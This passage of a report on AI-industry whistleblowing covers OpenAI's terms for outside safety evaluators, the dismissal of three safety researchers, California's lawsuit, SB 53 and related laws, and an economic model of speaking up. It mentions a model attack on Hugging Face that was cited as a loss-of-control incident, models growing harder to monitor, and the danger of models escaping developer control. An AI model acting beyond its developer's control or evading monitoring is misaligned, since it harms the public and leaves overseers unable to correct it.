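The access is considerable by past standards, and METR can set its own priorities within the agreed run. OpenAI said this was a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI plan to run another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will give independent findings to both the company and the public.

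OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two public reports, though Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its own limits essential to the agreement. Readers would know something was missing but might not be able to judge whether Apollo's conclusion was correct.

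The rules on what employees say are stricter. Apollo can talk to staff OpenAI has approved, and it can suggest others. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, if an approved engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had stopped working for two days, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If it found nothing and OpenAI refused to confirm the failure, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not the engineer's claim.

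The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer's remark may be wrong and Apollo's reputation would make it more convincing. But the duty to notify OpenAI makes Apollo a poor channel for whistleblowers. An employee who is afraid of managers needs to speak to an evaluator without the managers knowing, and these terms do not allow that for employees who are not on the list.

Anthropic's staff can talk to METR about any subject that isn't on a list of exceptions, whereas Apollo starts with a list of OpenAI employees it can talk to. Both restrictions can protect secrets, but Anthropic's leaves more room for unplanned conversations. This compares the announced rules, and either company could be more or less open in practice.

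### Objections to OpenAI's terms

All three researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. According to Mowshowitz's later post on TheZvi, they argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company, he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in their access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

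Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none would check whether OpenAI was following its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour that would have covered internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed study was narrower.

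OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but Altman had promised employee-like access without calling it a distant goal. Unlike most employees, the evaluators could not use Slack and needed permission to speak to most of the staff.

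In their October letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI continued the work and signed with METR, even though METR had since hired Greenblatt. The fear about access looks better founded, but nobody has shown that the dismissals led to the narrower terms, and Glaese had wanted to restrict outsiders' access before the leak investigation began.

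### Evidence of a chilling effect

Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. Both accounts are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with OpenAI. No current employee appears to have publicly confirmed them.

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's staff, who often post about the company, had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been frightened, been following legal advice, or thought the company was right. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, argued that embedded evaluators can do their job only if both they and the executives trust the safety researchers. She thought the dismissals had damaged this trust, though she was no longer at OpenAI to observe it.

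Even so, the dismissals probably had some effect. OpenAI removed three prominent safety researchers at once and did not publicly explain what the researchers had done. Other employees therefore cannot easily tell which conduct to avoid, and the simplest precaution is to avoid outsiders. They might take that precaution even if the company had good grounds for all three dismissals. An anonymous survey of safety staff, or a count of their contacts with outside researchers before and after October, would be better evidence than anything now public.

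### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its evaluators. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

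Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was predictable because OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. His office said the full extent was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was isolating its tests better and spending more on detecting misbehaviour.

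Bonta's description of OpenAI's culture resembles the three researchers' account, but reports of the lawsuit do not mention their dismissals. The case could still produce evidence about the dismissals if the state demands records of how OpenAI investigated the attack and what it let METR see. Those records would probably include messages to and from Korbak, which could show whether managers objected to particular disclosures at the time or only after the leak. Bonta's office has also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, which gives current employees a way to report outside the company. Balesni, Korbak and Wang do not appear to have filed their own lawsuit or regulatory complaint.

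## What the law and company policies protect

If Balesni, Korbak or Wang sued OpenAI, their lawyers would probably look first at SB 53, the California AI law that took effect in January 2026. It protects some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken, but only if certain employees give those warnings to certain people.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That is about 300 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed that threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties under the law.

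The strongest protection is for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of model weights that causes harm and a loss of control that kills or injures someone, according to the definitions published by FindLaw. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a court could read the definition of a covered employee broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of the safety team. No court appears to have decided yet. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

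A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if it results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
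- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so an honest and reasonable mistake does not remove the protection. The employee must report it to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. This list does not include the public, journalists or outside evaluators, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the law as protecting employees who warn the public.

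California's general whistleblower statute still protects employees who are not "covered" when they report illegal conduct. SB 53 makes that statute more useful because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Any employee who reasonably believes that the company has violated its framework can now report this as a violation of the law. But a company can limit its exposure by writing a vague framework that is hard to violate.

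Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and must share reports and responses each quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. Monthly updates would have helped Shane Jones, who never received even a tracking number for his complaints at Microsoft. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but an employee needs reasonable cause to have a claim for retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, have their identity leak, and have no protection under this part of the law.

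SB 53 uses the contributing-factor standard, so once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the retaliation, the company carries the heavier burden of proof. According to the employment section on FindLaw, a judge can order temporary relief early in the case, must consider the chilling effect on other employees, and can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. The Labor Commissioner can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliation, while other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. A company of OpenAI's size would worry more about damages and the evidence that might come out in a lawsuit than about the retaliation fine.

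### A worked example

Suppose a safety tester at OpenAI finds that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks and shut them down without human direction. She estimates that an attack would kill or seriously injure 60 patients. SB 53 protects her if she tells her manager or the Attorney General.

If she lowers her estimate to 40 patients, the danger no longer meets the threshold unless the attack would do more than $1 billion in damage. If the model attacks hospitals only when a criminal directs it, the danger probably falls outside the definition, no matter how many people might die. The Institute for Law & AI criticises both limits and expects the threshold to discourage reports because nobody can reliably calculate such numbers for a new technology.

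If OpenAI had publicly said that the model posed no serious cyber risk, and she reasonably believed that this was materially false, she might be able to report the statement as a violation of SB 53. A colleague in marketing who had seen the results could do the same. But SB 53 would not protect either of them for giving the results to a reporter or to METR.

### The federal bill

The federal proposal would cover more people and more kinds of danger. In May 2025 Senator Charles Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem.

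The bill covers reports of two kinds of problem. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI board members about the company's security would fit this well. The second is an "AI violation", which includes breaking federal law in developing or using AI and failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would probably cover every version of the hospital example if OpenAI ignored the danger.

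An employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. If the hospital tester earned $300,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work, she would receive $900,000 in back pay before interest. No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into private arbitration first.

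Under the bill, a whistleblower's initial complaint follows the procedure of an aviation safety law, which allows only 90 days to file. Legal 500 reports a six-year limit for filing a claim, but that limit applies to lawsuits, so an employee who relied on it might miss the 90-day deadline.

Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. The attempt evidently failed, since the bill was still pending in November. It is unclear whether anyone formally objected and, if so, who.

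In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. But on 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on the bill, in a 50 to 46 vote. Democrats voted against opening debate over military action involving Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Negotiators could still add the amendment to a final compromise text in December.

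Otherwise the bill will expire with the old Congress, and its supporters will have to introduce it again in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control the House and hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, though most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and is entering the House, includes AI whistleblower protections in his plans, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

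President Trump is a larger obstacle. In September he said the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, suggesting that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Grassley's bill might be easier for him to accept, because it only forbids companies to punish whistleblowers and doesn't regulate models. It probably has a better chance than most AI bills because it has support from both parties and little visible opposition from industry, though it had the same advantages in 2025 and didn't pass.

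### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report. SB 53 does not protect colleagues or relatives, which the Institute for Law & AI thinks could matter in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

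The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report to their employer or to a public authority. Unlike SB 53 and Grassley's bill, it also protects some disclosures to the public, for example if an authority has not acted in time or the danger is imminent. Once an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

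The directive protects only reports about breaches of the law, but the AI Act makes more dangers count as breaches. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. An employee who sees the company ignore such a risk can therefore often point to a legal duty. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened an online tool for reporting breaches. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An engineer in San Francisco could use it too, but would probably have no claim under European law if fired for it.

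New York and Illinois protect private-sector employees who report dangers. New York's general labour law also covers contractors, and it protects reports of illegal conduct or of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. New York's RAISE Act does not appear to add its own whistleblower protection.

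Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, and they name New York as the exception. But Illinois has also protected reports of substantial and specific dangers since January 2025, when it widened its general Whistleblower Act. In 2026 its legislature passed a separate law on the largest AI models, SB 315, which the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes as increasing transparency and accountability. On paper, a New York engineer worried about a danger short of catastrophe therefore has better protection than one in California, where most leading developers are based.

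### What the companies promise

Company policies can cover concerns that the law leaves out. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, has reviewed some of these policies. The table combines AIWI's findings in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* with scores it cites from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The scores measure how clearly each company has said that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop staff from blowing the whistle on safety.

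| Company | Full whistleblowing policy public in January 2026? | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 |
| Anthropic | No, but it had shared details and promised to publish | 10 |
| Google, including DeepMind | No | 7 |
| Meta | No | 0 |
| xAI | No | 0 |

A company received a zero if it had made no such statement in public, whether or not it enforces these agreements against whistleblowers. Google and Meta also prohibit retaliation in their general codes of conduct, but these codes usually contain little detail about who investigates a safety complaint or how.

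OpenAI published its policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI sees three main weaknesses. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may be voluntary, so an employee might be unable to enforce it in court. The policy does not clearly separate investigators from the legal department, human resources and senior executives. It also does not rule out using attorney-client privilege to keep an investigation secret. If OpenAI's lawyers interviewed people about a complaint, for example, the employee who made it might never see the notes, even in a lawsuit.

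By this measure, OpenAI was the most open of the five companies about its procedure. But a published policy, like Microsoft's written promises, doesn't show how a company has handled complaints.

### Applying the laws to the earlier cases

The following analysis is not legal advice. It assumes that SB 53 and Grassley's bill were both in force at the time and covered the employer, and that each person's account of what they reported is accurate. A court would also consider facts that are not public.

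| Person | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | No | Probably not |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Not for what he said in public | Not for what he said in public |
| Devin Kim | Probably, for his warnings about weapons | Probably |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang | Possibly for internal warnings, not for outside contacts | The same, with a somewhat better chance |

Even under SB 53 and the federal bill, ordinary employment law would have been Gebru's best protection. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper warned about bias, energy use and misleading text, none of which is a catastrophic risk under SB 53. It described problems with LLMs in general more than a specific danger that Google was ignoring, so it probably would not count as a report of an "AI violation" under the federal bill. Her complaint about discrimination at Google concerned the treatment of staff, which neither measure was written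 to cover.

SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from going to the authorities or to a manager, but the release that Kokotajlo refused to sign already allowed reports to government agencies. Its non-disparagement clause restricted public criticism, which SB 53 does not protect. The federal bill would cover him as a former employee and would forbid discrimination in the terms that apply after someone leaves. It would have helped him if OpenAI had cancelled his units because he had told a senator about a specific danger, but it would not have given him a right to speak to the *New York Times*.

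The joint safety board review that he said Microsoft skipped in 2022 was required only by an internal arrangement. If a large developer now included such a review in its published framework and then skipped it, any of its employees in California could report this to the Attorney General as a violation of state law.

Kim's case fits both laws best. He says he warned his manager, Jimmy Ba, that Grok might help people make biological weapons, one of the dangers SB 53 names. He moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025, so he was probably a covered employee from then on. His earlier work testing Grok might also have qualified him. He would have to show that he had reasonable cause to fear harm on the scale the law requires. His complaints about political bias would not count, and he would have to tie those about racial discrimination to a violation of some other law.

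The contributing-factor standard would help Kim a good deal, since his warnings need not have been the main reason for his dismissal. The federal bill would offer double back pay and stop xAI from requiring arbitration. But xAI dismissed Kim in September 2025, more than three months before SB 53 took effect.

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang. Balesni and Korbak were probably covered employees because they worked on monitoring models. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, has a weaker but reasonable claim to coverage. But OpenAI's complaints seem to be mainly about the three employees' contact with outsiders, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to an evaluator such as METR. Neither would protect Wang for signing the July letter, which was addressed to the public.

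They would have to rely on what they told people inside OpenAI. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a director and a senior executive, who may well have had the authority to act on it. It is less clear whether he described a specific danger. A model that escapes its developer's control is on SB 53's list, and losing the ability to read a model's reasoning could make an escape more likely. But a proposal that the whole industry avoid a type of design is quite different from a report that OpenAI's model posed a substantial danger, and it might be too speculative even for the federal bill.

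If the three could show that a qualifying warning contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove its case about the mishandled information. OpenAI could still win, because breaking a confidentiality rule can be a legitimate, independent reason for dismissal. The three made their clearest warnings in an open letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees, but the letter came after OpenAI had dismissed them, so it cannot have caused the dismissals.

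### Arguments against wider protection

Companies' most serious objection to wider protection is the risk to trade secrets. The federal bill addresses this by protecting only reports made inside the company or to the government. A 2016 trade secrets law already gives people immunity for confidential disclosures to officials, but only if they are reporting a suspected violation of law, so it may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The objection is stronger against protecting disclosures to journalists or evaluators. Lawmakers could allow disclosures to approved evaluators bound by confidentiality, which would have been relevant to Korbak's work with METR.

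Another objection is that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for a company to know which reports the law protects, which leaves some companies unsure whether they may dismiss someone. Sayidali and colleagues reply that courts applying this standard to federal employees have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. That reply is convincing for familiar dangers such as unsafe food, but less so for AI, where experts disagree about whether some dangers exist. But a precise threshold would leave some employees, such as the tester with an estimate of 40 patients, unsure whether they may speak.

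Wider protection could also attract opportunistic claims. An engineer who expects to lose her job for poor work might send the Attorney General a safety report to make the dismissal look like retaliation. The contributing-factor standard makes this tactic more attractive. SB 53 also lets an employee who wins recover legal fees but has no such provision for a company that defeats a bad claim.

There are some safeguards against weak claims. A whistleblower would need reasonable cause to believe what she reported, and a company with dated records of her poor work could prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. SB 53 expressly lets an employer discipline or dismiss someone for unrelated conduct, even while a temporary court order is in force. Neither law offers a reward for reporting. Some weak claims would still get through, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the genuine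 reports prevent, which nobody can yet measure.

Bullock and Arnold argue that these laws place very little burden on a well-behaved company, since it can comply by not punishing whistleblowers. This is truer of the federal bill than of SB 53, which also requires notices to staff and, at large developers, a reporting channel. Even so, Bullock and Arnold note that Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who is usually sceptical of AI regulation, reacted favourably to SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

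### Would federal law remove the state protections?

Several proposals in Congress would pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft, the Great American AI Act, that combined new whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build models, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. They later split it into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which covers the most capable models.

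Accounts differ on what would happen to SB 53. The Washington Examiner wrote that the June draft would not override state laws like it. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized". The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

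Whistleblower protection is not one of those areas, so a court might well leave SB 53's employment section standing. But much of that section's practical value depends on duties that the FRONTIER Act would remove. If California could no longer require a company to publish and follow a safety framework, an employee could no longer report a breach of that requirement. Covered employees could still report catastrophic risks. California's general statute also protects reports that a company has broken federal law, so it would cover breaches of any federal duties that replaced the state's. State laws that apply to every industry, like those of New York and Illinois, are even less likely to fall within a ban aimed at AI developers.

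The threat to SB 53 has eased somewhat since the election. In November, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, though Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a separate measure to stop states from enforcing their laws on certain AI risks, but Reuters could not establish its final terms. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to any of these bills to preserve state whistleblower laws. Grassley's bill has no clause overriding them.

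The federal government can also discourage new state protections without passing a law. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI safety bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting fellow Republican in the June primary and won a seat in the state Senate.

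## What the cases share and what they show about incentives

The table compares the main cases. The cost column records what each critic lost or risked, whether or not the criticism was the reason.

| Critic | Warning | Channel | Developer's stated response | Cost to the critic | Change that followed | How the warning has held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of GPT-2's staged release, 2019 | OpenAI was exaggerating the danger | Social media and press | The staged release was an experiment | None known | Full release after nine months | Right about GPT-2, less so about later models |
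| Gebru and Mitchell, 2020–21 | LLMs were biased, costly and misleading | Research paper and internal complaints | Gebru resigned; Mitchell moved confidential files | Both lost their jobs | Google revised its publication process | Mostly well, apart from one energy figure |
| Lemoine, 2022 | LaMDA was sentient | Executives, a senator's office, press | Unfounded claim; he broke confidentiality | Lost his job | None known | Badly |
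| Critics of Galactica, 2022 | The model invented science | Social media and press | It was a tool that users had to check | None known | Meta withdrew the demonstration | Well |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Companies were racing to build larger models | Open letter | The letter lacked technical detail | None known | No pause | Still disputed |
| Toner, 2023 | ChatGPT had set off a race | Think-tank paper | The paper could cause problems for OpenAI | Altman wanted her off the board | None from the paper | Well |
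| Jones, 2023–24 | Copilot Designer made sexual and violent images | Internal reports, then Congress and regulators | He should use internal channels | Had to delete a letter | Microsoft blocked some prompts | Well |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | OpenAI would not act responsibly | Resignation, press, open letter | Apology for the exit terms | Risked about $1.7 million, apparently lost nothing | OpenAI dropped the exit terms | One claim confirmed, forecasts still open |
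| Leike, 2024 | Safety came second to products | Posts after resigning | OpenAI had a lot more to do | Gave up his job | None clear | Partly supported |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | OpenAI's security was weak | Memo to the board | Dismissal had nothing to do with the memo | Lost his job | None known | Hard to check |
| Encode and The Midas Project, 2025 | OpenAI's restructuring harmed the public | Court brief, report, open letter | Subpoenas were routine | Legal work and lost time | None clear | A dispute over policy |
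| Kim, 2024–25 | Grok lacked safety tests | Managers, safety adviser, Musk | No public answer | Lost his job and, he says, equity | None known | General claim supported, weapons claim untested |
| Beiermeister, 2026 | Adult mode would not keep teenagers out | Internal objections | She discriminated against a colleague | Lost her job | OpenAI shelved the feature | Untested |
| Hitzig, 2026 | Advertising would corrupt ChatGPT | Newspaper essay | Advertisements would not affect answers | Gave up her job | None known | Too early to tell |
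| Coxon, 2026 | The AI race could kill everyone | Resignation posts | Amodei mostly agreed | Gave up his job and unvested equity | Outside evaluators, probably already planned | Mostly untestable so far |
| Robinson, 2026 | OpenAI's safety culture was broken | Magazine essay | OpenAI pauses work when necessary | Gave up his job | None known | Partly supported |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang, 2026 | Models were becoming harder to monitor | Internal proposals and contact with evaluators | They mishandled sensitive information | Lost their jobs | Evaluators arrived on restricted terms | OpenAI agrees about its latest model |

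### Patterns and exceptions

Nine people in the table lost their jobs against their will, counting Timnit Gebru, who Google says resigned. No company said it had dismissed anyone for giving a warning. In six of the nine cases, the company cited the person's handling of confidential or sensitive information.

Whether a warning was correct seems to have had little effect on whether the critic was punished. Blake Lemoine lost his job after making claims about LaMDA that were wrong, while Galactica's critics were right and faced no penalty. It mattered more whether the critic worked for the company and had taken information outside it. Shane Jones, who kept his job after writing to Congress and regulators, is an exception.

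Developers made changes fastest when complaints were specific, easy to check and easy to fix. Microsoft and Meta each acted within about two days of bad publicity, and OpenAI dropped its exit terms within a week of the first press report. Chief executives have agreed with broad warnings about the speed of the industry, but those warnings have not led to an agreed limit.

One of the most effective disclosures is missing from the table because the person who made it is still anonymous. In August 2025 Reuters published details of a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, according to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*. Because the employee had supplied a document, nobody had to rely on their word.

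Outcomes for critics vary more than either side tends to suggest. El Touny (2026), in *Whistleblowing as a Shield*, writes that AI whistleblowers became "industry pariahs". That hardly fits Jan Leike, who joined a rival within weeks, or Margaret Mitchell, who moved to Hugging Face. AIWI found that many of the whistleblowers it studied had founded non-profits or still worked in the field. It also claims that all of its named cases affected the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect, and a case has to attract scrutiny to become well known.

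### A simple model of the decision

An economist might describe the decision to speak up as a comparison of costs and benefits. An employee speaks if:

V > (p × L) + E − G

V is the monetary value of the expected change to the employee, after allowing for the chance that nothing changes. p is the chance of a penalty, and L is its size. E is the equity the employee would forfeit, and G is any gain in reputation or new work.

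Suppose an engineer finds a fault that could cause an accident costing a million people $1,000 each, or $1 billion in total. She thinks speaking up would make the accident one percentage point less likely, so the expected benefit to the public is $10 million. She would give up three cents of her own money to save strangers a dollar, which makes V $300,000. She puts the chance of dismissal at 20% and its cost to her at $1 million, and expects to gain $50,000 from new work.

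| Situation | Expected cost of speaking | Does she speak? |
|---|---|---|
| No threat to her equity | $150,000 | Yes |
| A 25% chance of losing $1.5 million in vested equity | $525,000 | No |
| Certain loss of that equity | $1,650,000 | No |

With these numbers, she stays silent if she thinks the chance of losing her equity is above 10%, so a threat like the one in OpenAI's exit terms can work even if the company never carries it out.

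The engineer bears nearly all the cost of speaking, while other people get almost all the benefit. For a colleague who has the same information but would give up only one cent to save strangers a dollar, V is $100,000, and he stays silent even without an equity threat. The public then loses an expected $10 million because one person could not afford to risk $150,000. Economists expect people to produce too little of any good whose benefits are shared this way, such as clean air, and the same reasoning applies to warnings.

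Each person who knows about a danger can also wait for someone else to report it. If the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague will speak anyway, her own warning is worth half as much to her, so she is no longer willing to give it. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic before Jacob Coxon resigned. *'Gambling with our lives'* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that one employee wrote in a staff group chat afterwards, "It's what we've all been saying."

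Speaking together reduces the risk to each person, because a company can dismiss one researcher much more easily than the hundreds who signed the July 2026 letter. The Irish Times reports that staff from several companies have since formed groups, including the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

Under the model, there can also be too many warnings. Someone who expects to gain $400,000 from publicity would speak even if V were zero, and the public and the company would suffer most of the harm from a false alarm. People also don't usually decide by calculation. In at least 40% of the cases that Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower had to overcome doubt that anyone would act on the report. Such doubt lowers V however much the person cares.

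### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. He had noticed that service on Nigeria's railways stayed poor despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about service had switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to demand improvements.

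AI researchers can leave easily because rival companies compete to hire them. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* notes that former OpenAI researchers with concerns about how OpenAI was run founded Anthropic. They gained control of a new company but could no longer take part in arguments inside OpenAI.

The loss matters most when critics leave at a higher rate than their colleagues. If ten members of a 20-person safety team are critics and ten people leave at random, about half of those who remain will be critics. If eight of the ten who leave are critics, only two of the ten who remain will be. The company can then truthfully report that most of its safety staff support a launch.

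OpenAI seems to have lost people in roughly this way in 2024, when about half of its safety-focused staff left. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for highly capable AI, followed in October, and that OpenAI moved the rest of his team to other groups. Some of these people may have left for ordinary reasons, and outsiders don't know how many of their replacements were equally critical.

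The possibility of exit can also make voice more powerful, because managers listen more carefully to people they are afraid of losing. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back mainly by threatening to leave together. Researchers concerned about safety could make the same threat, but it would be weaker if the company could easily replace them or was glad to see them go. A public resignation combines exit and voice, but each person can use it only once at a given company.

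### Evidence from other industries

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), which a journal published in 2010, Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed them. In a 2007 draft, they credited employees with exposing 19% of the frauds, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%. Ganz and Koch cite 40% for whistleblowers, so the share evidently depends on which frauds a study covers.

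Fulcrum Inquiry (2007) reports that in 82% of the cases with an identified employee whistleblower, that person alleged being fired, being pressured to quit or having their duties changed significantly as a result. This figure leaves out employees who stayed anonymous and so were harder to punish.

A 2011 survey of the general American workforce gives a much lower figure. According to the CFA Institute, it found that 45% of workers had observed wrongdoing. Of those, 65% reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation. Among those who stayed silent, 46% cited fear of retaliation. So for every 100 witnesses, about 14 said they had experienced retaliation and about 16 stayed silent at least partly out of fear of it. Much of the wrongdoing would have been minor, so the risk for someone exposing a fraud or a dangerous product is probably higher than 22%.

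Money seems to encourage reporting. Under the False Claims Act, Americans who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards affected detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits. In health care, where the government is a major customer, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care companies differ from others in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that also found people more likely to report when they could expect a payment, though it found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens their moral reasons for reporting.

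In the model, a reward increases G. The engineer's colleague would need an expected reward of slightly more than $50,000 to speak. Even a large prize may have a low expected value. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. At those odds, a prize would have to be about $27 million to be worth $50,000 to someone with an average tip, though an engineer with test results would have a much better chance. Such rewards also usually come out of a fine, so someone who reports a danger that breaks no law would typically get nothing.

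There is little evidence about AI staff in particular. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet in a meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned the risk of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% the risk of losing equity. Those reasons fit the model well, but the 82% is a weak measure of silence about danger because the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy. It would include someone who didn't challenge an exaggerated sales claim. "AI workers" could also include many people who have never worked for a leading developer.

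Some staff expect milder penalties than dismissal. According to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, one insider said that using official channels would probably lead to "subtle, indirect consequences". A worse project or a slower promotion would be hard to prove as retaliation and would not appear in a table like the one above.

### Economic research at OpenAI

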